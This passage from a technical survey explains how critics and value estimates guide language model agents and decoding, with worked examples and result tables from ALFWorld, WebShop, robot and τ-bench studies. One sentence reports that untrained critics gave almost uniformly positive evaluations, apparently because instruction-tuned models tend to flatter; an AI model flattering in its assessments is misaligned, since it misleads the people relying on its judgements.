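Standard Q-learning takes this maximum over every available command, and ALFWorld can have 50 of them. With five candidates, the agent has far fewer commands to try and values to learn. The values now describe an agent that will later take the best of the model's proposals, so they usually lie between the values under the model's own play and under perfect play. If the model never proposes going back to the sink once the agent is at the desk, "go to desk" gets a low value, which is correct for this agent.

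Yan and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld tasks such as putting a cellphone on an armchair. They trained one critic while the agent played and another from a fixed set of recorded transitions. The table gives success rates with Qwen-1.5 7B, where a single candidate means the model acts alone.

| Critic and test tasks | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained during play, familiar tasks | 19% | 62% | 77% | 65% |
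| Trained during play, new tasks | 4% | 38% | 42% | 42% |
| Trained on recordings, familiar tasks | 19% | 80% | 81% | 77% |
| Trained on recordings, new tasks | 4% | 46% | 50% | 50% |

The gain from one candidate to five is large in every row. The differences among 5, 10 and 15 candidates are less certain, because the experiment had 28 training tasks and 26 new ones, so a single task changes a success rate by about 4 percentage points. Yan and colleagues suggest that a larger set is more likely to contain the best command, but also commands that the critic never saw in training.

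The critics also worked with models other than the one that had supplied candidates during training. On familiar tasks, Qwen-1.5 4B never succeeded alone, but it succeeded 46% of the time with ten candidates and the critic trained during play, compared with 35% for the 32-billion-parameter model alone. On new tasks, the small model with the critic succeeded 25% of the time and the large model alone 33%. Much of the critic's benefit was therefore specific to the tasks it was trained on.

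In ALFWorld, α was 0.01, so an advantage of 0.05 in estimated value multiplied a command's odds of being chosen by about 150. The agent therefore nearly always took the command that the critic ranked first. The experiment is good evidence for letting a language model shortlist commands and a critic choose among them. It is weaker evidence about how best to balance the model's probabilities against the critic's values, since the probabilities had almost no influence once a command was on the list.

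### Fewer recorded examples in Overcooked

A short list of candidates helped even in games with few commands. The language model could not complete the Overcooked salad task or Frozen Lake by sampling one command per state. The agent with the critic completed both, and learned from fewer episodes than standard reinforcement learning agents.

On recorded play of the salad task, CQL-Prior needed more than 90% less training data than the standard method, conservative Q-learning (CQL). CQL lowers its value estimates for actions that are missing from the recordings. CQL-Prior does the same but considers only the language model's candidate actions. Chopping each of the two vegetables earns a reward of 0.2 and serving the salad earns 1, so a perfect episode is worth almost 1.4.

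| Recorded transitions | CQL | CQL-Prior | Imitation of the recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 1,000 | 0.32 | 1.01 | 0.57 |
| about 4,000 | 0.32 | 1.19 | 0.91 |
| about 12,000 | 0.32 | not reported | 0.53 |
| about 24,000 | 1.33 | 1.31 | 0.74 |

With 12,000 transitions, CQL had learned to chop the vegetables but not to serve the salad. CQL-Prior usually served it after learning from 1,000, and the 90% figure comes from this comparison. With 24,000 transitions the two methods did equally well, so the shortlist sped up learning without raising the final score. The saving could be much smaller at that final score, which CQL-Prior had not reached with 4,000 transitions. The transition count also leaves out queries to the language model, which Yan and colleagues reduce by storing its proposals for situations that recur.

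How the model proposed commands also mattered. When Qwen-1.5 7B wrote freely and the program extracted a command, the model alone solved 19% of the ALFWorld tasks. When the program scored each listed command and sampled from the scores, the model alone solved none. This may be because the printed scoring formula applies the exponential function to the probabilities themselves. Since these lie between 0 and 1, no command can become more than about 2.7 times (e) as likely as another, so with dozens of commands the choice is close to random.

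### Counting the prior twice

Yan and colleagues' procedure doesn't multiply by the prior in the formula, because the sampling has already applied it. In a hundred samples at the sink, "go to desk" appears about 60 times, "clean mug" 30 times and "open drawer" 10 times. If the program weights each sample by exp(Q/α), an action's total weight is proportional to its number of copies times exp(Q(a)/α). As the number of samples grows, this weight becomes proportional to p(a) exp(Q(a)/α), a limit that Yan and colleagues prove.

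A program that samples candidates this way and also multiplies each weight by the model's probability effectively weights each action by p(a)² exp(Q(a)/α). At α = 0.25, this lowers the probability of "clean mug" from 0.88 to 0.80 and the chance of success from 71% to 66%. The error is more serious at α = 1, where the probability of "go to desk" rises from 0.46 to 0.65. The value difference now has to outweigh four-to-one odds in favor of "go to desk", so "clean mug" becomes the more likely action only when α is below about 0.5.

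If the program removes duplicate candidates, the list no longer shows how often the model proposed each action, so multiplying by the probability is correct. Without that multiplication, the prior affects only which actions reach the list. With all three actions on the list and α = 0.25, "open drawer" would then get a probability of 0.045, three times what the rule gives it. Omitting the multiplication matters little when the critic is accurate, but it removes the protection against an unlikely action whose value the critic has overestimated.

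### Actions that the model never proposes

A small sample can leave out a useful action. An action with probability p is missing from k independent samples with probability (1 − p)^k. "Clean mug" has a probability of 30%, so it is missing from five samples with probability 0.7⁵, or 17%. At α = 0.25, such omissions and the uneven numbers of copies of each action reduce the agent's chance of success from 71% in the limit of many samples to about 61%. An action with a probability of 1% is missing from 95% of lists of five, and the program would need 69 samples for an even chance of including it.

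A critic cannot raise the probability of an action that is not on the list. If the model gives that action zero probability, taking more samples does not help, because the rule multiplies that zero by exp(Q/α). For example, a model that learned only from the expert with the two boxes would never propose peeking under a lid.

A poor result can therefore mean that the list had no good action or that the critic failed to select a good one from it. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026), a study of robot planning, separates these causes by comparing the outcomes of candidates from the same state. If none of them leads to success, a better critic would not have helped.

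In *Keep CALM and Explore*, Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-2, a small language model, on transcripts of people playing 590 text adventures. In one classic game, *Zork I*, the vocabulary allows about 200 billion four-word commands, almost none of which do anything. GPT-2 narrowed these to the 30 it found most likely, and a network that had learned action values from the game's rewards chose among them. The list has no duplicates and the choice depends only on the values, so GPT-2's probabilities affect only which commands are on the list.

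On 28 games that GPT-2 had not seen, the agent averaged 9.4% of the maximum score, compared with 5.6% for a system of handwritten rules. Choosing at random from the same 30 commands earned 1.8%, so the likelihoods alone were not enough. With only 10 candidates, the agent's average fell to 5.6%. Yao and colleagues think that the ten likeliest commands are mostly simple ones, such as "east", and that the longer list adds useful complex ones, such as "open case with key". The agent averaged 9.6% with 20 candidates and 9.2% with 40, but each variant was trained only once, so these small differences mean little.

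Yao and colleagues also asked whether the list of candidate commands limited the agent's score. The agent's best scores while exploring averaged 14.7%, compared with the 9.4% at which it settled, so the candidates allowed better play than the network learned to produce. Commands missing from the list might have allowed still better play, and a learner that received the valid commands from the game averaged 13.0%.

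### A skill's success and the task's return

In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) gave a mobile robot a set of short skills, such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the apple". Given an instruction such as "I spilled my drink, can you help?", PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, assigned a probability to the description of each skill. Their method, SayCan, multiplied this probability by a value function's estimate of the chance that the robot could complete the skill from its current position. The robot carried out the skill with the highest product and then repeated the calculation.

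Ahn and colleagues derive the product by assuming that a skill that fails contributes nothing to the task, and that a skill that succeeds contributes with the probability the language model assigns to it. On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, human raters judged 84% of the plans correct when the robot used the product and 67% when it used the language model's probabilities alone. The difference was largest for the 11 instructions that depended on the current state of the room and the robot, where correct plans rose from 18% to 64%. The value function may not account for all of the overall gain, because letting PaLM write each step freely and matching it to the most similar skill gave 74% correct plans without one.

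The second factor is the chance that the robot can complete the next action, not the action's value for the whole task. Suppose a robot at the sink can reach the desk 95% of the time, wash the mug 85% of the time and open the drawer 90% of the time. Multiplying these chances by the language model's likelihoods gives 0.57, 0.26 and 0.09, so the robot carries the dirty mug to the desk. Only the likelihoods reflect whether it should. Multiplying them instead by the chance that the whole task succeeds after each action gives 0.06, 0.24 and 0.005, so the robot washes the mug.

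SayCan's errors fit this analysis. Ahn and colleagues attribute 65% of them to the language model and 35% to the value function. In the longest tasks, most failures came from PaLM ending the task too early, for instance after the robot had brought only one of two objects. An estimate of the whole task's return could correct this error, but SayCan's value function estimates only how well each skill works.

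### A prior that data can override

A learner should eventually be able to ignore the language model if it is wrong. Zhang and colleagues designed LINVIT, an algorithm that can. It estimates the effects of each action from experience, adds a bonus for actions it has seldom tried, and subtracts λ times the KL divergence from the language model's policy (λ has the role of α). It also takes the action whose value is most uncertain on a fraction of its steps.

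A small enough penalty weight λ keeps the prior from doing lasting harm. If the best policy's divergence from the language model's policy adds up to D over an episode, its penalty is λD. The policy that maximises return minus penalty must score at least as well on that objective, and its own penalty cannot be negative, so its return is at most λD below the best possible. Setting λ = ε/(2D) limits the loss from the prior to ε/2, which leaves another ε/2 for errors in the estimates. For the single decision at the sink, D is log(1/0.30), or 1.20. At α = 0.25, the bound on the loss is 0.30, and the actual loss is 0.80 − 0.714, or about 0.09.

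A small D allows a large λ, so the learner can rely heavily on a language model that is nearly right. Zhang and colleagues also say that the number of episodes needed is proportional to D, although the formula in their theorem includes D only through the choice of λ. The guarantee does not hold if the language model gives the best action zero probability, because D is then infinite.

For their experiments, Zhang and colleagues simplified the method. The simplified agent looks a few commands ahead and takes the sequence that maximises

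estimated value of the state reached + λ × the sum of the commands' probabilities

The exact rule would use log-probabilities, which can penalize an unlikely command enough to outweigh any value. With raw probabilities, an unlikely command can lose at most λ compared with a certain one. This makes it easier for values to override the model's prior, but the agent still considers only commands that the model proposes.

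With GPT-3, this agent completed 97% of the 134 ALFWorld tasks, compared with 93% for Reflexion, a method in which the model retries a task after writing notes on its failures. Unlike an ordinary player, the agent ran copies of the game to see where each pair of commands led, and it scored each outcome with a program that counted how many of the task's conditions were already true. The language model wrote that program, and a person checked it. The success rate shows how well the combination can work when value estimates are good, but not how much the prior contributed.

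### Reweighting single tokens

The same rule can apply to each token as the model writes, a technique known as value-guided decoding. Researchers have used it mainly to make answers more helpful or less harmful without retraining the model. A separate reward model scores complete answers, and a value function predicts that score from an unfinished one. Since adding a token to a text has only one possible result, the action value of a token is the value of the text that includes it:

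π(token | text) ∝ p(token | text) × exp(V(text + token)/α)

Computing V for every token in the vocabulary would be too slow. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a common shortcut of evaluating only the k most likely tokens and giving all others the value of the current text. A token outside the top k can therefore still appear, unlike a command missing from an agent's list.

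The values should assume that the program will also guide the later tokens. *Transfer Q* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) points out that an earlier method instead used the values of the unguided model. Those values are too low for openings that only a better model would continue well, just as the value of "go to desk" changes if someone more competent takes over at the desk. *Transfer Q* estimates the values from answers by a model that has already had preference training, and reports up to 1.45 times the average reward of the earlier method. Liu and colleagues instead train the value function a second time, on answers guided by its first version. In a dialogue test, GPT-4 preferred the guided answers to the original model's 77.5% of the time.

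Guiding every token is unnecessary and sometimes makes results worse. In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the rule only where the model's next-token probabilities have high entropy, meaning that several continuations are plausible. They tested open Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on harmful requests, general instructions and questions that invite false answers. For nearly every model, the best score came from guiding between 20% and 80% of the tokens. Guiding the same share of tokens chosen at random worked less well, so the benefit did not come only from intervening less.

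Hu and colleagues attribute the harm from guiding every token partly to noise in the value function. Suppose the model gives the right token a probability of 0.98 and a wrong one 0.02. With α = 1, as in their main experiments, an error of 4 points in favour of the wrong token raises its probability to 53%. The average scores of the models they tested ranged from about −21 to 16, so 4 points is not a large error. When the model is almost certain, it is usually right, so the value function is more likely to make its choice worse than better.

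For an agent, the gate could miss the errors that matter most. Hu and colleagues found that an entropy threshold of about 1.0 worked best across their tests. If the model at the sink writes only the three commands, the entropy of its first word is 0.90 (using natural logarithms). A program with that threshold would not intervene, and the agent would still usually go to the desk. A model that made this mistake with more confidence would have a lower entropy. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens have large effects. Their tests scored written answers and did not include agents acting in an environment.

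### Reweighting a robot's movements

Robot policies that learn by imitation are behaviour clones too, and the demonstrations they copy vary in quality. In *Steering Your Generalists*, Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues (2024) found that Octo, an open robot policy, could grasp a toy mushroom and carry it towards a cloth but often dropped it too early. In another task, it held a piece of sushi for too long and missed the pot.

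V-GPS follows the same steps as Yan and colleagues' method. The policy samples K movements, a critic gives each one a score Q, and the robot picks one with probability proportional to exp(Q/α). A movement is a set of continuous numbers, so no two samples are identical, but the prior still affects the choice because more samples fall where the policy assigns higher probability. V-GPS never needs these probabilities as input, so it can improve a policy that its developers offer only as an online service.

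Nakamoto and colleagues trained a single critic on about 175,000 recorded demonstrations from two kinds of robot, and used it with five policies on 12 tasks, half of them on a real robot arm. All five policies improved, with a reported gain of 82% on the real-world tasks. The same critic helped policies with different designs and training data, which suggests that the policies often proposed a good movement but did not reliably choose it.

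Sampling takes time, which matters more to a moving robot than to an agent in a text game. *RynnValue* (2026) describes a successor in which the program predicts the result of each candidate and picks the one that most reduces the estimated time to finish the task. Each decision takes about 1.44 seconds with four candidates, including 0.33 seconds for scoring, and about 0.8 seconds with two. A self-driving system, *DriveZero* (2026), replaces the temperature with a margin. The car takes the policy's most likely action unless another candidate's score is higher by a set amount, which keeps small errors in the critic from changing the car's behaviour.

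*Guided Action Flow* (2026) uses the critic while the robot policy is still generating a movement. The policy starts with random numbers and refines them over several steps, during which the program shifts the unfinished movement in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. The robot can then make a movement that the policy might not have produced in a handful of samples. This method requires access to the policy's intermediate steps and a critic that is reliable both for the movements in its training data and for those that fall between them.

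## How action values are estimated for language model agents

Any method that reweights or ranks candidate actions needs an estimate of their values. The environment seldom provides one, because most tasks give only a single reward at the end. That reward does not show which actions contributed to success or failure. Researchers therefore estimate action values from sampled continuations, recorded steps, search trees or the language model's own judgements. Most of their experiments use open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, in simulated environments.

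### Averaging the returns of rollouts

The most direct method is to take the action, let the agent finish the task, and repeat. If K rollouts have returns G₁ to G_K, the estimate is

Q̂(s, a) = (G₁ + G₂ + … + G_K) / K

In a shortened mug task that ends after two commands, the agent washes the mug and then either goes to the desk, for a return of 1, or opens the drawer, for a return of 0. If it goes to the desk in four of five rollouts, the estimated value of "clean mug" is 0.80. When the true value is 0.80, an estimate from five rollouts is typically off by 0.18, and one from a hundred rollouts by 0.04.

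The rollout average has no error except sampling noise, but it requires many rollouts. Estimating the values of five candidate actions at each of 20 steps, with 16 rollouts per action, takes 1,600 rollouts, and the environment must return to that step's state before each one.

A critic can estimate action values with fewer rollouts per state by learning from many states. It is trained on states, actions and the returns that followed, and its loss is the average of (Q(s, a) − G)², where Q(s, a) is the predicted return and G is the actual return. If 80% of the returns are 1 and the rest are 0, a prediction of 0.80 minimizes the loss. The critic can therefore learn the average return from a single rollout per action if similar states recur. *S3AC* (2026), a method for training reasoning models, fits its critic to the final return of each response in this way.

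### Learning from the next estimate

*Temporal-difference learning* does not wait for the end of the task. It moves the estimate for an action towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next state:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a)]

Here η is a step size between 0 and 1. In the two-command task, suppose η is 0.5, γ is 1, and the estimated values of the command "clean mug" and of the state that follows it, standing at the sink with a clean mug, both start at 0.5. After one successful episode, the state's estimate rises to 0.75 because its target is the final reward of 1. The estimate for "clean mug" stays at 0.5 because its target is the state's old estimate, which was also 0.5. After a second success, the estimate for "clean mug" rises to 0.625. If its target were the return itself, it would have reached 0.75 after the first episode.

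Temporal-difference learning starts more slowly but makes better use of data. Suppose that in ten episodes the agent is at the sink with a clean mug in hand. In nine of them the mug was clean from the start, and eight of those succeed. In the tenth the agent washed the mug itself, and that episode fails. Averaging returns gives the action "clean mug" a value of 0, because the agent took that action only in the failed episode. Temporal-difference learning gives it 0.80, because eight of the ten episodes that reached the next state succeeded. The method needs only recorded steps, with no restarts, but an error in the value of one state spreads to every action that leads there.

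*Generalised advantage estimation* mixes the two methods. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets how much the target relies on later rewards and estimates. When λ is 1, the target is the actual return, and smaller values give more weight to the critic's current estimates.

### AgentPRM: promise and progress

Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, trained a critic for agents with this mixture. The agent plays each training task 16 times, and the critic assigns a number Mₜ to the action at step t. The training target for that action is

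Q̂ₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …, where δₜ = rₜ + γMₜ − Mₜ₋₁

At the last step, the target is the outcome reward. Suppose the critic's estimate was 0.30 after the agent walked to the sink and is 0.60 after "clean mug", and the next command completes the task. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95 (the λ Xi and colleagues used), the target for "clean mug" is 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.98. With these settings, the outcome's weight in the target shrinks by 5% for each step that remains. The weight is 77% for the first of six actions, the limit they set in WebShop, and 38% for the first of twenty, the limit in their other two environments.

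Xi and colleagues call the predicted action value *promise* and its change from one action to the next *progress*. In these environments the next state is certain and the only reward comes at the end, so the value of a state equals the value of the action that led to it. Progress is therefore the advantage. The loss penalises errors in both:

½(Mₜ − Q̂ₜ)² + β[(Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁) − (Q̂ₜ − Q̂ₜ₋₁)]², with β = 1

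For example, suppose two successive targets are 0.30 and 0.80. A critic that predicts 0.40 and 0.90 has the same promise error as one that predicts 0.40 and 0.70. But the first critic predicts the correct increase of 0.50, so its progress penalty is zero, while the second predicts an increase of 0.30 and has a penalty of 0.04.

Xi and colleagues argue that promise alone would undervalue a necessary detour, such as opening a login page before posting a comment. But a correct action value already credits the detour, since the agent cannot post without logging in. Subtracting the previous action's value also cannot change the order of candidates in the same state, because they all share that previous action. The progress term can therefore help only by making the trained critic more accurate. It seems to do so, because results fell when the researchers removed it.

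They tested the critic with beam search, which keeps several partial episodes, samples several next actions for each, and retains those with the highest scores. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-3B with eight partial episodes and eight candidate actions for each. The column for BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, shows average reward on a scale of 100. The other columns show success rates.

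| Method | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on demonstrations, no search | 46.0 | 67.4 | 29.8 |
| Search, critic of final outcomes | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Search, each action labelled with its episode's reward | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| Search, AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

With 90 to 100 tasks in each test set, the advantage in WebShop is clear, but the advantage in BabyAI is negligible. A model with 0.5 billion parameters reached 62.5% in WebShop but only 32.9% in TextCraft, where a copy trained on its own successful episodes scored the same. Searching this widely means scoring up to 64 candidates per step and requires several copies of the environment, which a live website would not provide.

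Xi and colleagues also report that their labels outperform rollout labels in the same WebShop search, 76.0% to 70.5%, and that the rollout method used 1.9 times as many tokens. Their rollout label is 1 if *any* of 16 continuations succeeds and 0 otherwise, rather than the average defined above. Under that rule, the expected labels for the three commands at the sink are 0.81 for "go to desk" (true value 0.10), 1.00 for "clean mug" (true value 0.80) and 0.56 for "open drawer" (true value 0.05). The rollout critic also learned from one starting episode per task instead of 16. The result favours AgentPRM's method over a common shortcut, but does not show how the method compares with a plain average.

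### Labels from a tree search

A critic that only ranks candidate actions does not need accurate values. Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2024) relied on this in *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*, where they trained a critic on pairs of better and worse actions.

The pairs come from Monte Carlo tree search, a method that grows a tree of possible episodes. In each round, the program walks down the tree, samples five new actions from the agent where the tree ends, plays on to the end of the task, and uses the final reward to update the average value of every state on the path. On the way down it picks the branch with the highest value of

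V(s) + √(2 ln N(parent) / N(s))

where N counts visits. After ten visits to the parent, a branch with an average of 0.60 over six visits scores 1.48, and one with 0.30 over two visits scores 1.82. The search tries the weaker-looking branch next, because it knows less about it. It stops after 30 rounds, or as soon as it finds an episode with the full reward.

Zhai and colleagues then follow the best episode found. At each step, its action becomes the better member of a pair, and the alternative with the lowest estimated value becomes the worse one. A separate small model, Phi-1.5, learns from the pairs with the loss used in DPO:

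−log σ(β log[π(better)/π₀(better)] − β log[π(worse)/π₀(worse)])

Here σ is the logistic function, π is the model being trained, π₀ is a copy of it from before training, and β is 0.1. The trained critic's score for an action is β log(π/π₀). If training doubles the probability of one action and halves that of another, their scores are 0.069 and −0.069. These scores are not probabilities of success. Adding the same amount to both leaves the loss unchanged, so the critic learns to rank the actions in a state but not how much return to expect from them.

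When the agent later works on a task, it samples five candidate actions at each step and takes the one with the highest score. It doesn't need to build a search tree or undo steps. The table shows average rewards, each over 100 test tasks. HotPotQA is a set of questions that the agent answers by searching Wikipedia. For each benchmark, all four agents used the same critic, which was trained on Phi-3-mini's episodes.

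| Agent | WebShop, alone | WebShop, with critic | HotPotQA, alone | HotPotQA, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

For Phi-3-mini, choosing the best of five complete episodes by their true rewards gave rewards of 0.50 in WebShop and 0.34 in HotPotQA. Choosing an action at every step did as well or better without using the true rewards, presumably because it can combine good actions that would otherwise be in different episodes. Labels for single steps also mattered, since a critic trained on pairs of whole episodes raised the WebShop reward only to 0.50.

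The critic ordered 83% of new WebShop pairs correctly and 67% of new HotPotQA pairs. Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference to HotPotQA's all-or-nothing reward and to the search stopping at the first full success, which leaves many branches with few visits. Even so, fewer than 400 pairs, from about 250 questions, were enough for a significant gain on HotPotQA. The main source of added computation during use is the extra sampling, which multiplies the agent's output by five.

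### The model's own judgement of success

Dong, Duan and Zhang (2025), in *Enhancing Decision-Making of Large Language Models via Actor-Critic*, dispense with a separate critic. Their method, LAC, asks the language model itself how each candidate would turn out. The model first writes an imagined continuation u of the episode, including the environment's replies. The program then reads off the probabilities that the model gives to the words "GOOD" and "BAD" as the next token:

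Q(s, a) = log [p(GOOD | s, a, u) / p(BAD | s, a, u)]

If the two probabilities add up to one, this is the log-odds of success. The program combines Q with the action's likelihood using the reweighting rule and takes the action with the highest result.

Scores on this scale rank actions in the same order as the probability of success, but the gaps between scores are different. Raising the judged chance of success from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70 to Q, about as much as raising it from 0.33 to 0.50. In the reweighting rule, a small difference in the chance of success between two actions judged nearly certain to succeed can therefore outweigh a large difference in their likelihood.

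One ALFWorld case shows how the judgement can help. The task is to put a saltshaker in a drawer, and the agent has found one in a cabinet but has not picked it up. The most likely command is to go to the drawer. In the imagined continuation of "take saltshaker 1 from cabinet 2", the agent is holding the saltshaker, and that command gets the higher Q value.

LAC adds no value network, but its main results in ALFWorld and BabyAI-Text (a text version of BabyAI) come from fine-tuned models. Dong and colleagues trained each model on 18 example episodes in which every action has a short explanation and a verdict of GOOD or BAD. They compared LAC with ReAct, in which the model writes out its reasoning before acting. The table gives success rates on ALFWorld's usual test set.

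| Method | CodeLlama-7B | Gemma-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, not fine-tuned | 20% | 54% | 31% | 34% |
| LAC, not fine-tuned | 39% | 59% | 71% | 57% |
| ReAct, fine-tuned | 38% | 70% | 73% | 65% |
| LAC, fine-tuned | 79% | 84% | 78% | 79% |

LAC uses more computation per step because it generates a possible continuation and a judgment for each candidate action. It still used less computation per task than most of the methods it was compared with, because its episodes were shorter, while unsuccessful agents often used every step allowed.

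### Why a success judgement might be better than a likelihood

LAC takes its success judgements from the same kind of model whose action likelihoods mislead, but there are two reasons to expect the judgements to be better. First, each judgement follows a stated goal and concerns that goal, while the likelihood of "go to desk" reflects everyone who would walk to the desk for any purpose. Second, the imagined continuation moves the judgement to a later point in the episode, where failure may be obvious. Judging that a dirty mug on the desk is not a clean one is easier than foreseeing this failure at the sink. This fits Klissarov and colleagues' finding that models compare situations better than they choose actions.

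This method is also open to doubt because "GOOD" is itself a token, and its probability measures how often that verdict would follow in text. A model that fails to account for the dirt when it chooses a command may also fail to account for it when it predicts the consequences, and then rate the result as good.

The results in Dong and colleagues' appendix make it possible to test the critic separately. The table shows averages across their four models on two BabyAI-Text tasks, with 50 episodes per model. In "no critic", the model still gets written comments on its earlier actions, as it does in LAC. "Critic only" ignores the likelihoods.

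| Task and use of the labelled examples | LAC | No critic | Critic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object, examples in the prompt | 37.0% | 32.0% | 38.5% |
| Go to an object, fine-tuned on examples | 64.5% | 44.0% | 57.0% |
| Pick up an object, examples in the prompt | 24.0% | 25.5% | 19.5% |
| Pick up an object, fine-tuned on examples | 36.5% | 36.5% | 37.5% |

The critic clearly helped in only one of the four rows, after fine-tuning on labelled verdicts. The researchers used that same task to choose the weight of Q for each model, taking the best of five settings. When the examples were only in the prompt, adding the critic raised the average by 5 points in one task and lowered it by 1.5 in the other, and both changes are within the noise.

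The results on WebShop, where Dong and colleagues did no fine-tuning, support the same conclusion. With only written comments on past actions and no critic, CodeLlama bought a fully matching product in 21% of tasks, compared with 32% under LAC. The other three models gained little from the critic. Two stayed at 46% and 39%, and the third rose from 31% to 32%. The critic raised the average reward for all four models, by between 0.001 and 0.067.

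When the program obtained the judgement by prompting the models to write a probability of success, instead of by reading token probabilities, average reward fell for three of the four models. The models often wrote 0.5, which does not distinguish between the candidates.

Dong and colleagues also found that Q rises over time in successful ALFWorld episodes (a correlation of 0.34 with the step number) and falls in failed ones (−0.41). This shows that the Q estimates track how well an episode is going. But a critic must also rank different actions in the same state, and a score could track an episode's progress without doing that.

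When the researchers also fine-tuned the acting model on the 18 episodes, LAC did worse because the model began to favour commands that were frequent in them. For example, when told to heat an egg, it took an apple from the fridge. Dong and colleagues think judgements are easier to learn than a policy from so few examples, which may explain why fine-tuning on verdicts helped. On this evidence, a small model's judgements of success are a weak guide to action values without fine-tuning, but a little labelled data can improve them.

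### Critics that read hidden states

A language model computes a lot about a situation before it writes anything, and a critic can reuse those computations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes a common design that adds a small output layer, called a value head, to the acting model. Another design trains a second model of similar size as the critic, which roughly doubles the resources needed for training.

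*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) replaces that second model with a linear formula that predicts the expected reward for a prompt. Its inputs are hidden states from the end of the prompt and the end of the language model's reasoning, along with the average uncertainty of the tokens the language model wrote. The formula is trained on several responses to each prompt, each with a reward of 0 or 1, to minimise the squared difference between its prediction and the average reward of the other responses to that prompt. Leaving out the response that supplied the hidden states stops the formula from learning to recognise whether that response is right.

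This probe was as accurate as a separate full-size critic, and often more accurate, on mathematics, programming, tool use and instruction following, with models that included GPT-OSS-120B. However, the probe received a response as well as the prompt, while the critic received only the prompt. The researchers then used the probe's predictions as a baseline in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Qwen3-4B's average score rose from 25.8 to 50.1, compared with 49.3 when it was trained with a full-size critic that estimated a value for every token. The probe's main advantage is that it needs less computation, since the hidden states already exist and fitting a linear formula takes almost none.

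The probe estimates the value of a prompt rather than the value of an action. Where the next state is certain and rewards come only at the end, an agent program could estimate an action's value by having the model read the state that the action leads to and applying the probe there. The program would have to try each candidate action or predict its result. Luo and colleagues' probes ranked individual moves and products, but from values that the researchers had computed separately. Choi and colleagues name tasks with many turns as future work.

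### Critics that write their evaluation

An agent can learn from a numerical score that an action is poor, but not what to do instead. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic that outputs text. The same language model is used for every role, with a different prompt for each.

The critic first predicts a short summary of what will happen after an action. Its training adapts temporal-difference learning to text. For each recorded step, the model summarises the likely future from the state that followed, then combines that summary with what actually happened into a target description. Training then makes the model more likely to produce such a description from the original state and action alone. The loss is the KL divergence between the predicted and target distributions over descriptions, and the data can be single steps from older versions of the agent.

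The model then critiques the action based on the predicted future and uses the critique to rewrite the action. In one customer service example, a shopper asks for "a couple of exchanges", but the rules allow only one change to an order. The agent is about to submit the first exchange. The model predicts that the second will fail, so it revises the action to ask the shopper whether anything else needs changing. A critic that ranks candidate actions could have selected this one only if the agent had already proposed it.

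Finally, training makes the agent more likely to write the revised action on its first try. The table compares the method with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with a numerical critic, and with a variant that samples four actions and learns from the one with the most favourable critique. The figures are success rates in 20 Questions and in two customer service settings from the τ-bench test, of which the agents trained only on retail.

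| Model and method | 20 Questions | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 17.2% | 31% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, best of four by critique | 24.2% | 29% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rewriting by critique | 26.0% | 42% | 22% |
| QwQ-32B, PPO | 24.0% | 52% | 41% |
| QwQ-32B, best of four by critique | 31.4% | 51% | 36% |
| QwQ-32B, rewriting by critique | 32.1% | 56% | 43% |

Most of the gain in 20 Questions came with either kind of critique, while most of the gain in retail came from rewriting. With the larger model, the critique method had only a small advantage over PPO in customer service. On competition mathematics, where the agent gives a single response, the method scored 4 points higher than PPO with the smaller model and slightly lower with the larger one.

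A written evaluation may rest on an unlikely outcome, since the experiments used only one predicted future per action. An untrained critic can also be too generous. Hong and colleagues found that an earlier method, which showed the model four rollouts and asked for an assessment, produced almost uniformly positive evaluations on τ-bench. They suspect this is because instruction-tuned models tend to flatter. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) addresses this by training the critic. The program samples 16 critiques of the same unfinished episode, lets the agent continue once after each, and rewards each critique according to the result.

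A critic can also reason in text before it outputs a numerical value. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) tested such a critic on mathematics problems. On familiar data it was only modestly more accurate than an ordinary numerical critic, but on AIME 2024 its squared error was less than half as large.

### Using a critic with a different agent

An action's value depends on what the agent does afterwards, so the same action can have different values for different agents. Suppose the drawer at the sink holds a clean mug. The original agent rarely looks for one there, and "open drawer" has a value of 0.05 for it. A second agent that checks what it sees might succeed 95% of the time after opening the drawer and 80% of the time after washing the mug. A critic trained on the first agent's episodes could estimate that agent's values accurately but would steer the second agent away from its best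 action. More rollouts by the first agent would not fix this, because they would only make the estimates of the first agent's values more precise.

The same problem arises when one agent changes during training. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that a reward model can stay fixed, but a critic has to change with the policy whose return it predicts. Choi and colleagues refit their probe at every step on recent responses, and its accuracy held steady throughout training.

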